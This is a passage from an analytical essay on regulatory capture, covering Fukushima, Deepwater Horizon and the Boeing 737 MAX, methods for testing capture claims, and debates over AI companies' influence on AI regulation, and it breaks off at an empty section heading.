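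The tsunami evidence is similar. New earthquake guidelines in 2006 led the agency to tell operators to recheck their old plants. TEPCO was supposed to finish rechecking Fukushima Daiichi in 2009 but privately planned to take until 2016, and the agency did not press it. Both had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the plant's site could cut off all its power. The reactors that melted down stood 10 metres above the sea, and in 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres. The company gave the agency this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

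The power companies' federation had also lobbied for years to keep measures against severe accidents voluntary. According to the commission, the companies feared that compulsory measures would force long reactor shutdowns and help people who were suing them. The commission concluded that the operators had reversed their proper relationship with the regulators, who knew less than the companies and let them decide what to require and when. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

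This case fits the definition of regulatory capture more closely than most, because the documents record what the industry asked for, and the regulators repeatedly granted it. Nolan McCarty's explanation, that officials depend on firms for knowledge, accounts for part of this. But it does not explain why a regulator would ask the companies to justify a decision it had already made in their favour.

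Some of the commission's other arguments were weaker. In a preface to the English version, Kurokawa attributed the disaster to Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. GEPR (2012), an energy policy website, agreed that the government had been a victim of capture but pointed out that if the causes were peculiar to the Japanese, nuclear plants everywhere else would be safe. It also noted that the passage where the commission uses the word "captive" is about the federation's lobbying over international recommendations on radiation protection. That lobbying is evidence of how the agency and the industry dealt with each other, but stricter radiation limits would not have prevented the tsunami from flooding the plant.

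Japanese courts have been more cautious about whether the regulators could have prevented the accident. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe damages to evacuees, because a sea wall designed for the tsunami TEPCO had calculated would probably have failed. The real tsunami was much larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented. In 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives on charges of professional negligence. These rulings weaken the claim that capture caused the meltdowns, but they do not contradict the commission's finding of capture, since a regulator can defer improperly to a company even if a stricter decision would not have prevented the accident.

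### Japan's new regulator

One stated purpose of the 2012 law that created Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority is to solve the problems that arise when one organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear power. The authority comes under the environment ministry, but its chairman and four commissioners exercise their powers independently. They serve five-year terms, and the prime minister needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint them or to dismiss them for misconduct. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator can be a commissioner. The authority must publish rules on operators' donations to commissioners' research.

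The Nuclear Regulation Authority's founding law also contains what officials call the no-return rule, which forbids the government to transfer the authority's staff to any ministry or agency that promotes nuclear power. The rule allowed exceptions for the first five years. Japanese civil servants usually rotate between posts, so without such a rule, an inspector at the old agency could expect to return to the economy ministry and work for people whose plans he had obstructed. The law is much looser about moves to private employers, barring only those that might make the public distrust an official's fairness.

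The rule also does little about people who join the authority from the economy ministry. By 2022 former ministry officials held the three most senior posts on the authority's staff. Although they could not return to the ministry, they could still bring its outlook with them. The authority also has staff on loan from nuclear companies, and the number has risen significantly since 2012, according to CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear group. Kanna Mitsuta's *Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation* (2026) reproduces the group's list of about 40 people on loan from power companies, reactor makers and contractors, around 4% of the authority's 1,064 staff.

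People on loan to the authority may not do work related to their employer or hold a post in which they could approve its applications. But the list of people on loan includes an employee of a Chubu Electric subsidiary at the authority's office in Hamaoka, the site of Chubu's nuclear plant. The rule may keep this person away from decisions about the parent company, but most of the work at a small office next to Chubu's reactors presumably concerns Chubu.

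Critics' most serious charge is that the authority now loosens rules when the industry asks. After Fukushima, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension to 60. An industry body asked the authority to stop counting the years a reactor spent shut down toward the limit. In July 2020 the authority answered that parts can also deteriorate during a shutdown and would need individual assessment. But it also wrote that it was not the regulator's role to decide how long reactors may operate. Mitsuta argues that the authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, later stressed this statement to justify giving up the limit.

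In 2023 the Diet moved the limit into a law administered by the economy ministry, and reactors can now run for more than 60 years by not counting some of their time offline. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports that the authority will instead examine each reactor at 30 years and at least every ten years after that. One of the five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the plan because no new scientific finding supported it. The law took full effect in June 2025 (Kanahori and Kume, 2025, *Japan's Nuclear Policy Marks Dramatic Shift With New Law*). The industry got what it had asked for, but the elected government also wanted more nuclear power after energy prices rose in 2022.

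A dispute over protection against terrorism is harder to explain by energy policy. Operators must build a separate facility from which staff could cool a reactor after an attack, such as a deliberate airliner crash. They used to have five years from the approval of a plant's construction plan. In 2025 they requested three more years for every plant, and the authority refused in February 2026 because the causes of the delays were not beyond the companies' control, according to FoE Japan's *Draft Questions for the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2026). Six weeks later the authority approved a plan to count the five years from when a reactor begins operating, Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026) reported.

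For one reactor at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, this moves the deadline from September 2029 to April 2031, according to JAIF. The reactor was due to begin commercial operation in April 2026, so it could run for five years without the facility rather than about three years and five months. The authority describes the facility as a backup that makes existing protection more reliable. FoE Japan, a campaign group, responds that the existing protection includes mobile equipment that workers would have to move into place and connect during an emergency. The authority has yet to explain convincingly why companies that did not deserve more time should get it by another route. Counting the deadline from when a reactor starts makes some sense because an idle reactor is less dangerous, but that was equally true in February.

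The authority has also made decisions that a captured regulator would have been unlikely to make. In 2020 two reactors at Sendai had to shut down because their operator had missed the same kind of deadline. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of security failures, and it kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath the reactor. This was its first such refusal under the rules it wrote after Fukushima.

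Outsiders can also see more of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's dealings with the industry. Its log of meetings (2026) records that on 13 April seven officials spent two hours with 39 representatives of an industry body, preparing for a discussion of changes to licensing. The imbalance is a concern, and Mitsuta complains that critical experts and citizens' groups get no such meetings. However, much of what regulators and companies said to each other before 2011 became known only through a parliamentary commission.

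### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, had approved the drilling. It also leased out the seabed and collected the government's share of the revenue, which came to billions of dollars a year. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) traces this conflict to 1982, when Interior Secretary James Watt put revenue collection and safety under one agency.

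The department's inspector general had been investigating the agency for years. An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both its head and Congress, and can subpoena company records. The inspector general's 2008 reports covered an office near Denver that collected the government's royalties as oil and gas rather than money, then sold the oil and gas. Nearly a third of the office's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and some had taken drugs or had sex with people from the industry.

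Christopher Carrigan, who traced the agency's enthusiasm for drilling to voters and legislators, argues that this scandal does little to explain the failure to prevent the blowout. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises an early version of his case. Most of the misconduct took place in the revenue unit, which was far from the safety offices and did different work. It also seems unlikely that the revenue staff corrupted the inspectors, because several official reports cited by The Regulatory Review found that the agency's offices struggled even to send each other data on oil production.

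Carrigan puts more weight on the agency's conflicting duties. Congress and successive presidents had told it to open up the seabed quickly, raise money and keep drilling safe, and they cared most about the first two. According to Wallach's summary of Carrigan's *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), the agency was carrying out its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the agency sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. An agency in that position can neglect safety even if no one in the industry asks it to.

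The argument is persuasive about the Denver office but less so about the whole agency. In May 2010, a month after the explosion, the inspector general reported on the office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, whose staff did inspect offshore platforms. Inspectors there had accepted hunting trips and tickets to a college football game from companies they oversaw. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it, and recorded no violations. An informant said that some inspectors let companies fill in the inspection forms, but the investigators could not confirm this. They also found that gifts had become much rarer after the agency dismissed a regional supervisor in 2007.

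A presidential commission led by Bob Graham, a former senator, and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, found better evidence of influence on the rules themselves. It could not subpoena witnesses, but it could reconstruct the offshore drilling regulator's rulemaking from public records. In 1991 the regulator had proposed requiring companies to adopt formal safety management plans. The industry objected and promised to adopt them voluntarily, and almost twenty years later the regulator still had no general requirement. In 2003 the White House also opposed an attempt to make companies report more of their accidents and near misses.

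The delay to the safety plans looks like corrosive capture, since firms opposed a rule and the regulator held it back for two decades. But the White House's part in the later dispute supports Carrigan, because an agency whose political superiors don't want a rule will struggle to make it, however independent it is of the industry. The commission concluded that the root cause was a "failure of industry management" rather than capture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) quotes this conclusion, although it does blame the industry's influence over the agency. Carrigan is probably right that political priorities explain more of the failure than the gifts do, but the industry's resistance to particular rules deserves more weight than he gives it.

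Interior Secretary Ken Salazar broke up the agency within weeks of the explosion. By October 2011, separate offices handled seabed leasing, safety enforcement and revenue collection. The safety office finally required companies to have safety plans, and in 2016 it set stricter standards for the equipment that seals a well in an emergency. The Trump administration relaxed parts of those standards in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023.

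Breaking up the US Minerals Management Service would have solved the problem if royalty collectors had been corrupting inspectors. It did much less to limit the influence of political priorities, because the leasing and safety offices still answered to the same secretary. Japan's reform went further by taking the nuclear regulator out of the economy ministry, though parliament could still remove the regulator's control over the limit on reactors' lifetimes.

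### How a Boeing employee signs for the government

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design in 2017, with Boeing employees doing most of the checking on its behalf.

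Delegated certification works as follows.

1. Congress gives the FAA authority to certify aircraft designs, and allows it to delegate examination and testing to qualified private people.
2. The FAA authorises Boeing to do this work under a manual of procedures that the agency approves. Boeing has had this authorisation since 2009.
3. Boeing chooses employees to act for the FAA. It has had around 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.
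4. For each new design, Boeing submits plans listing the rules that apply and the tests or analysis that will show the design meets them. The FAA decides which plans to check itself and which to delegate.
5. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and write up the results.
6. One of the employees acting for the FAA compares the results with the rule and signs a form to state that the design complies. The signature counts as the FAA's own finding.
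7. The FAA issues a certificate for the design, relying on these signatures and on whatever it has checked itself.

Before 2009 the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who reported to the agency. Under the newer system, the engineers report to Boeing managers, who also influence their pay and promotion. An engineer who refuses to sign off may therefore delay a project that matters to her boss.

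Delegating many tasks to manufacturers is sensible, because no regulator could check every seat bracket and the person who knows most about a bracket usually works for the company that makes it. But regulators tend to delegate more over time. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including the plan that covered MCAS.

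### What the House committee found

The House transportation committee, chaired by the Democrat Peter DeFazio, investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. It could subpoena documents and witnesses, and obtained around 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The committee's Democratic majority produced the report, and Republican members did not endorse it.

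The decisive evidence came from Boeing's internal records. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX, so it had a strong reason to play down anything new. Minutes from 2013 show employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, Boeing had also found that a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay that could be catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA about this result.

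A whistleblower gave the committee a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016 among its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not establish that anyone approved an unsafe part, and employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But Boeing collected the answers itself, two years before the first crash, so the crash could not have influenced them.

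All this shows a firm misusing power that the regulator had delegated to it. Evidence that Boeing influenced the FAA's own officials came from decisions in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists. For example, the specialists thought fragments from a bursting engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that changing the design was impractical. The rudder cables had nothing to do with the crashes, so this decision suggests how FAA managers treated Boeing in ordinary disputes.

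There is also a good argument that the FAA was more deceived than captured, since a company that has captured its regulator has little need to lie to it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal fraud charge. But both explanations can be true of different officials. The pilots misled FAA staff who decided what training to require, while the FAA managers who overruled their own engineers already knew what the engineers thought.

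Congress also had an interest in who was blamed. Aircraft makers had lobbied for the FAA to delegate more work to them, and the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 made it harder for the agency to take that work back. The House passed the act by 398 votes to 23, about a month before the first crash. As with offshore drilling, the regulator was partly doing what legislators wanted.

### Delegation since the crashes

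A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee whom Boeing selects to act on the agency's behalf, and prohibits managers from interfering with these employees' work. It also set up a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit these employees work in so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against them. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The panel also found that safety messages from senior management were not reaching much of the workforce.

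A month earlier, a panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build and sent more inspectors to its factories. It had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and of each new 787 in 2022.

Boeing has since recovered some of these powers. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some individual aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare the defects its inspectors find with those Boeing's employees find. If its inspectors find many more, the difference should be investigated.

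Earlier the same month, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the member had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The member was in the same position as the employees who answered the survey nine years before. The proposed fine was small compared with the price of one aircraft, and would do little to deter a manager trying to meet a delivery date.

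### Judging a regulator after a disaster

The Diet's commission was convinced by documents about rules that Japanese regulators had postponed or dropped, which recorded both the industry's requests and the regulators' responses. The House committee had excellent evidence about what people at Boeing knew, but less about why FAA officials gave way. At the Minerals Management Service, the most shocking evidence, about sex and drugs, was the least relevant because it concerned an office that did not regulate drilling. The twenty-year delay to a safety rule was a much better reason to suspect capture, but it attracted far less attention.

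Investigators work backwards from the disaster, which makes capture look more likely than it was. An accident that a rule would have prevented can happen only if the regulator did not make the rule or did not enforce it. An inquiry into such an accident is therefore certain to find a missing or neglected rule, whether the regulator was captured, short of staff, deceived by the company or unlucky. The omission will usually have saved the industry money, which supplies a motive.

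Warnings are misleading for a similar reason. Suppose a regulator receives fifty warnings about remote dangers, acts on forty and sets aside ten after a reasonable look at the evidence. If one of the ten comes true, investigators will find a file showing that somebody predicted the disaster and an official did not act on the warning, but they are unlikely to open the files on the other nine. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended rated that ending as more probable than people who didn't know. Telling them to ignore the ending did not help much.

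According to Wallach, James Kwak concedes that the financial crisis presents the same difficulty, because it is hard to know whether deregulation was clearly against the public interest given what people knew at the time, even if it looks that way now.

Not all criticism of regulators depends on hindsight, however. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency relied on a reminder to pilots about what to do and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Its officials may have sincerely believed that the reminder would be enough until the software was ready, but the risk was knowable at the time.

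The best way to avoid hindsight bias is to examine a regulator's decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out, and Japan can now do so. In September 2023 the Nuclear Regulation Authority judged Chubu Electric's estimate of the strongest earthquake its Hamaoka plant should withstand to be broadly adequate. In February 2025 an informant told the authority's staff that the company had manipulated the data, and in January 2026 the authority halted its review of the plant. Mitsuta says at least one of the three contractors that surveyed Hamaoka's geology has also worked at almost every other Japanese nuclear plant. Yamanaka has declined for now to check those plants for similar manipulation. An inquiry could ask why the authority missed the problem and whether his refusal is reasonable, and its conclusions would not be influenced by knowledge of an accident.

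## How to test a claim of capture

People allege capture after disasters, when an inquiry will almost always find a neglected rule, and also before anything has gone wrong, often over draft rules. Carpenter and Moss propose a standard for both situations. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

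### What an accuser has to show

The statement about the public interest must be specific enough that evidence or argument could refute it. "The agency should have protected the public" is useless, because people could cite any bad outcome as a breach of it. A better statement is "The agency should have required eight hours of backup power, because that would have cost much less than the expected damage from a blackout." The agency could answer this by showing that it gets the cost or the risk wrong.

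In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes as the benchmark. Congress has passed them, the president has signed them and the courts have upheld any that were challenged, so the standard doesn't depend on the accuser's politics. But an industry may have shaped the statute. Aircraft makers lobbied for the 2018 law that made it harder for the Federal Aviation Administration to take work back from them, and the agency would pass the test by following that law.

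People who allege capture most often leave out evidence of action and intent. Many follow George Stigler, who told researchers to infer a policy's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and he presumed they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. But the rule might equally have survived because the public liked it or because American law is hard to change.

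Even a frank document can be weaker evidence of capture than it seems. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". His letter records only what one lawyer expected the commission to do, though scholars have quoted it for generations as evidence of capture.

The Japanese power companies' campaign to keep severe-accident measures voluntary nearly meets the whole standard, but the gifts to royalty collectors in Denver do not, because nobody has linked them to a change in a safety rule.

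Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since firms rarely write down an intention to harm the public. That is reasonable when deciding whether to call a particular agency captured, but the standard would miss too much if governments had to meet it before taking preventive measures. For example, a government can make officials sell their shares without first proving that shares have corrupted anybody.

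### Whether capture can be measured at all

Cary Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, is more doubtful. He points out that observers can see lobbying but not whether it influenced the regulator, because influence means that the regulator would otherwise have decided differently. The benefit to industry is also hard to define. Firms that persuade a regulator to impose costs of $5 billion rather than $50 billion have done well, but they are still $5 billion worse off than with no rule. If the $50 billion rule would have cost far more than it was worth, their lobbying may also have helped the public.

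There is also no agreed unit for measuring capture, so one skipped inspection might count, or it might take a hundred. Carpenter agrees that nobody has settled on a set of warning signs, and he cannot find an ideal body to apply them. Courts can tell whether an agency departed from a statute but are badly placed to judge whether industry pressure was the reason. Inspectors general have the powers to find out, but he worries that they are too busy. Universities are not ideal either, because they take money from companies and governments.

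These doubts are a good reason not to rank agencies by how captured they are, but they matter less for a claim about one decision. Suppose an agency's staff drafted a refusal, the company then telephoned the director, and the director approved the application the next day without new evidence. The draft is fairly good evidence of what the agency would have decided without the call.

### Comparing drafts with final rules

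American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Researchers can therefore compare what the agency first proposed, what each group asked for and what the agency finally did. Suppose a draft gives hospitals 24 hours to report a dangerous device, manufacturers ask for 72 hours, a patients' group asks for 12, and the final rule allows 72. One such change means little, but the same pattern across many rules would suggest that manufacturers have more influence than patients.

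In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee applied this approach to almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, that other commenters did not, and that the influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias. A team including Daniel Carpenter, Devin Judge-Lord and Susan Yackee (2024) examined over 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash, and found that wealthier organisations had more success in changing the text of the rules.

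This is evidence of influence, which is only part of capture. A manufacturer might get 72 hours because it showed that hospitals could not identify the fault any sooner. Agencies can also consider a comment without adopting it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules by a researcher named Love, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

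Comparing drafts can also underestimate influence, because the first draft may already contain what the industry wanted. Firms would then ask for few changes, and a researcher would find little difference between drafts. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency proceedings on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

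*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI for signs of information capture, in which firms gain control of decisions through the volume and complexity of the material they supply. But businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

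That counts against the idea that AI companies overwhelm officials with citations. But the researchers left out reports attached to comments as supplements, where a company might well put its technical material. They also didn't measure what agencies did with the material they received. A company with access to senior officials may not need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

### Closed circles of buyers and suppliers

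A claim of state capture needs a different test, which must show that the corrupt deals form a network. The Zondo Commission showed this by tracing payments. Fazekas and Tóth's *From corruption to state capture* looked for such networks in public data on more than 53,000 Hungarian government contracts from 2009 to 2012, worth over €11 billion in total.

The researchers first gave each contract a corruption risk score between 0 and 1, using warning signs such as a single bid, a call for tenders missing from the official journal, or unusually long conditions for bidders. To check that a sign was relevant, they tested whether it was associated with less competition. When bidders had five days or fewer, including a weekend, the probability of a single bid was 21.2% higher than when they had more than 20 days. A short deadline favours a firm that has seen the specifications weeks early, as Bosasa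 had in South Africa.

Fazekas and Tóth then drew a network linking each public body to the firms that won its contracts. They sorted organisations by their average risk score and by how much their scores varied between partners. An organisation with consistently high scores counted as fully captured, and one with high but variable scores as partially captured. About 60% fell into one of these two groups. Some organisations also formed communities that traded mostly among themselves. In 2009–2010, 32% of organisations belonged to a community in which more than two-thirds of the members were captured.

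The 60% figure depends heavily on the labels. In 2009–2010 the "partially captured" group had an average risk score of 0.304, compared with 0.268 for the "clean" group and 0.332 for all organisations. The partially captured group therefore scored below average, and it is hard to see why it should count as captured. The fully captured group scored well above average, at 0.549.

The score also measures risk rather than proven corruption. Firms with direct political connections scored higher, as expected, but only by 0.011. Some clusters have innocent explanations, such as a rural council that keeps hiring the only two road builders in its district. The method is most useful for helping investigators decide where to look. It could have drawn attention to Bosasa years before anyone leaked its emails, but investigators would still have had to find evidence such as those emails.

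Fazekas and Tóth also compared the periods before and after Viktor Orbán's party won the 2010 election and centralised the government. Fully captured organisations moved closer to the centre of the network relative to other organisations. The researchers do not claim that the new government caused this, partly because it had reorganised the public administration at the same time.

### Forty applications

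Suppose a regulator has decided 40 applications, half of them from firms that employ its former staff.

| Applicant | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Firms employing former staff | 18 | 2 |
| Other firms | 12 | 8 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the ten refusals fell at random on the 40 applications, the probability that exactly k of them would fall on firms with former staff is

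C(20, k) × C(20, 10 − k) / C(40, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This comes to 0.0282 for two refusals, 0.0040 for one and 0.0002 for none, or about 0.032 in total. An equally large gap in favour of the other firms would be just as surprising, so the two-sided probability is about 0.065.

Researchers conventionally treat a result as more than chance only if the figure is below 0.05. The result here, 0.065, narrowly misses that threshold, but this does not show that the regulator is innocent, and 0.065 is not the probability that it is. One more approval for a firm with former staff would have lowered the figure to 0.020. With the same approval rates and twice as many applications, it would have been about 0.004.

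A larger sample would not show whether officials favoured former colleagues if the applications differed in quality. Suppose the regulator approves every complete application and half of the incomplete ones, whoever sends them. If firms with former staff sent 16 complete applications and 4 incomplete ones, and other firms sent 4 complete and 16 incomplete, the regulator would approve 18 from the first group and 12 from the second. The first group would gain from hiring people who know how to complete the forms, without any official favouring it. A researcher could compare only complete applications, but this would mislead if officials were more willing to call a former colleague's application complete.

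Frontier AI has both problems, too few cases and too little similarity between them. The study of leniency among patent examiners was possible because patent offices decide many fairly similar applications, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. If a regulator considered eight models, four from developers that employ former officials and four from other developers, and approved all of the first four but only one of the others, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.14. Only a complete split, with all four models in one group approved and all four in the other refused, would bring it below 0.05. The models would also differ in their abilities and safeguards, and the tests applied to them would probably change between releases.

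Records of individual decisions are more useful than approval rates. If the regulator's testers recommended a delay and their director approved the release, an investigator needs to know who spoke to the director in between and what new evidence arrived. Sound new evidence could clear the regulator even if a former colleague had called the director.

### Research on influence over AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and firms' superior knowledge make AI especially prone to capture. These are good reasons to look for capture, but they do not show that it has happened.

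*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to look for capture. The researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials consider, came up as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

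Most of the experts feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that this applied. One said that developers were not trying to build barriers because they had not yet succeeded commercially, a reason that no longer holds. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars.

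Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also named 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to economic competitiveness, which illustrates how hard it would be to agree on a benchmark. The interviews help explain how influence works, since many of the relevant conversations are private. They cannot establish how often it succeeds, and people who worked for the companies might have described the same meetings differently.

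Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms that could enable capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. Companies and governments most often justified themselves by saying that regulation stifles innovation.

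The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count partly reflects what journalists chose to cover, and a mechanism can be present without changing any policy. The claim that regulation stifles innovation may also be true of a particular rule. Many of the 249 instances are therefore evidence that industry tried to influence policy, but not that policy changed or that the public was worse off. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless describe the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law, and the count is not enough to support that claim. The list of 27 mechanisms is more useful as a guide for investigators, who could check which of them affected a particular rule.

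### Whether AI companies want rules that shut out rivals

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the leading AI companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, accused them of wanting to form a cartel. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named.

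The conservative commentator Erick Erickson developed the charge in a Townhall column, arguing that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb easily and startups cannot. In his essay, Amodei asked for audits but left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more. Erickson also pointed out that early investors in Anthropic, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, fund groups that campaign for AI safety. He disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written nearly all of the column at his request. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the column is not an admission by Anthropic.

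Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. But a law can exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts most of its duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei cited that exemption when Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, and added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. In 2023, Altman wrote that regulatory capture was bad and that rules should leave less capable models alone.

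Erickson names Meta as the competitor with most to lose, and also says that it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. A company that rich can pay for audits, but a rule against publishing model weights could hurt it, because Erickson's concern is with Meta's open models. Such a rule would deserve much more suspicion than an audit requirement, even though publishing weights carries a risk that nobody can undo.

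Some of the companies' critics think their safety concerns are sincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he warned against letting them form a "safety cartel", because cheaper models threaten their business. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called it suspicious that the companies asked to slow down just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. She thinks they are worried about both safety and money.

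One fair test of a capture claim is whether people supported regulation before they had a business to protect. The early record on this favors the companies. Altman called for governments to regulate advanced AI in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Moskovitz's foundation was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic was founded. Those actions are hard to explain as attempts to protect businesses that had not started. Commercial interest may still have influenced the companies since then, particularly in which rules they prefer.

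The companies' requests to lawmakers fit Sacks's charge of capture poorly. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models from the bill SB 1047, and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. The legislators largely agreed, although the governor later vetoed the bill. A company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would more likely have wanted the agency. OpenAI opposed the bill. It had also lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and in 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. However, Altman proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, which is better evidence for Sacks's charge.

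Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge is unproven. Amodei's September proposal was a request, which cannot by itself show that policy has changed. Sacks's word "bid" is accurate in that respect. If Congress adopts a licensing law, the relevant details will be whom it covers, what it costs a new entrant, and whether the leading companies asked for any requirement that burdens rivals without making a model safer.

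Accusing others of capture can serve a commercial interest too. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that make the accusation are sincere, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. The firm invests in AI startups, which would gain if the accusation discredited a costly rule. For *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), the political scientist Susan Yackee studied interest groups involved in 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents. She gave the groups a common definition of capture, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were still more likely to say that the process was captured. The losing groups may be right, but an accusation of capture is weak evidence on its own, whether it comes from a company that opposes regulation or a campaigner who wants more.

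### Whether industry money blocks rules

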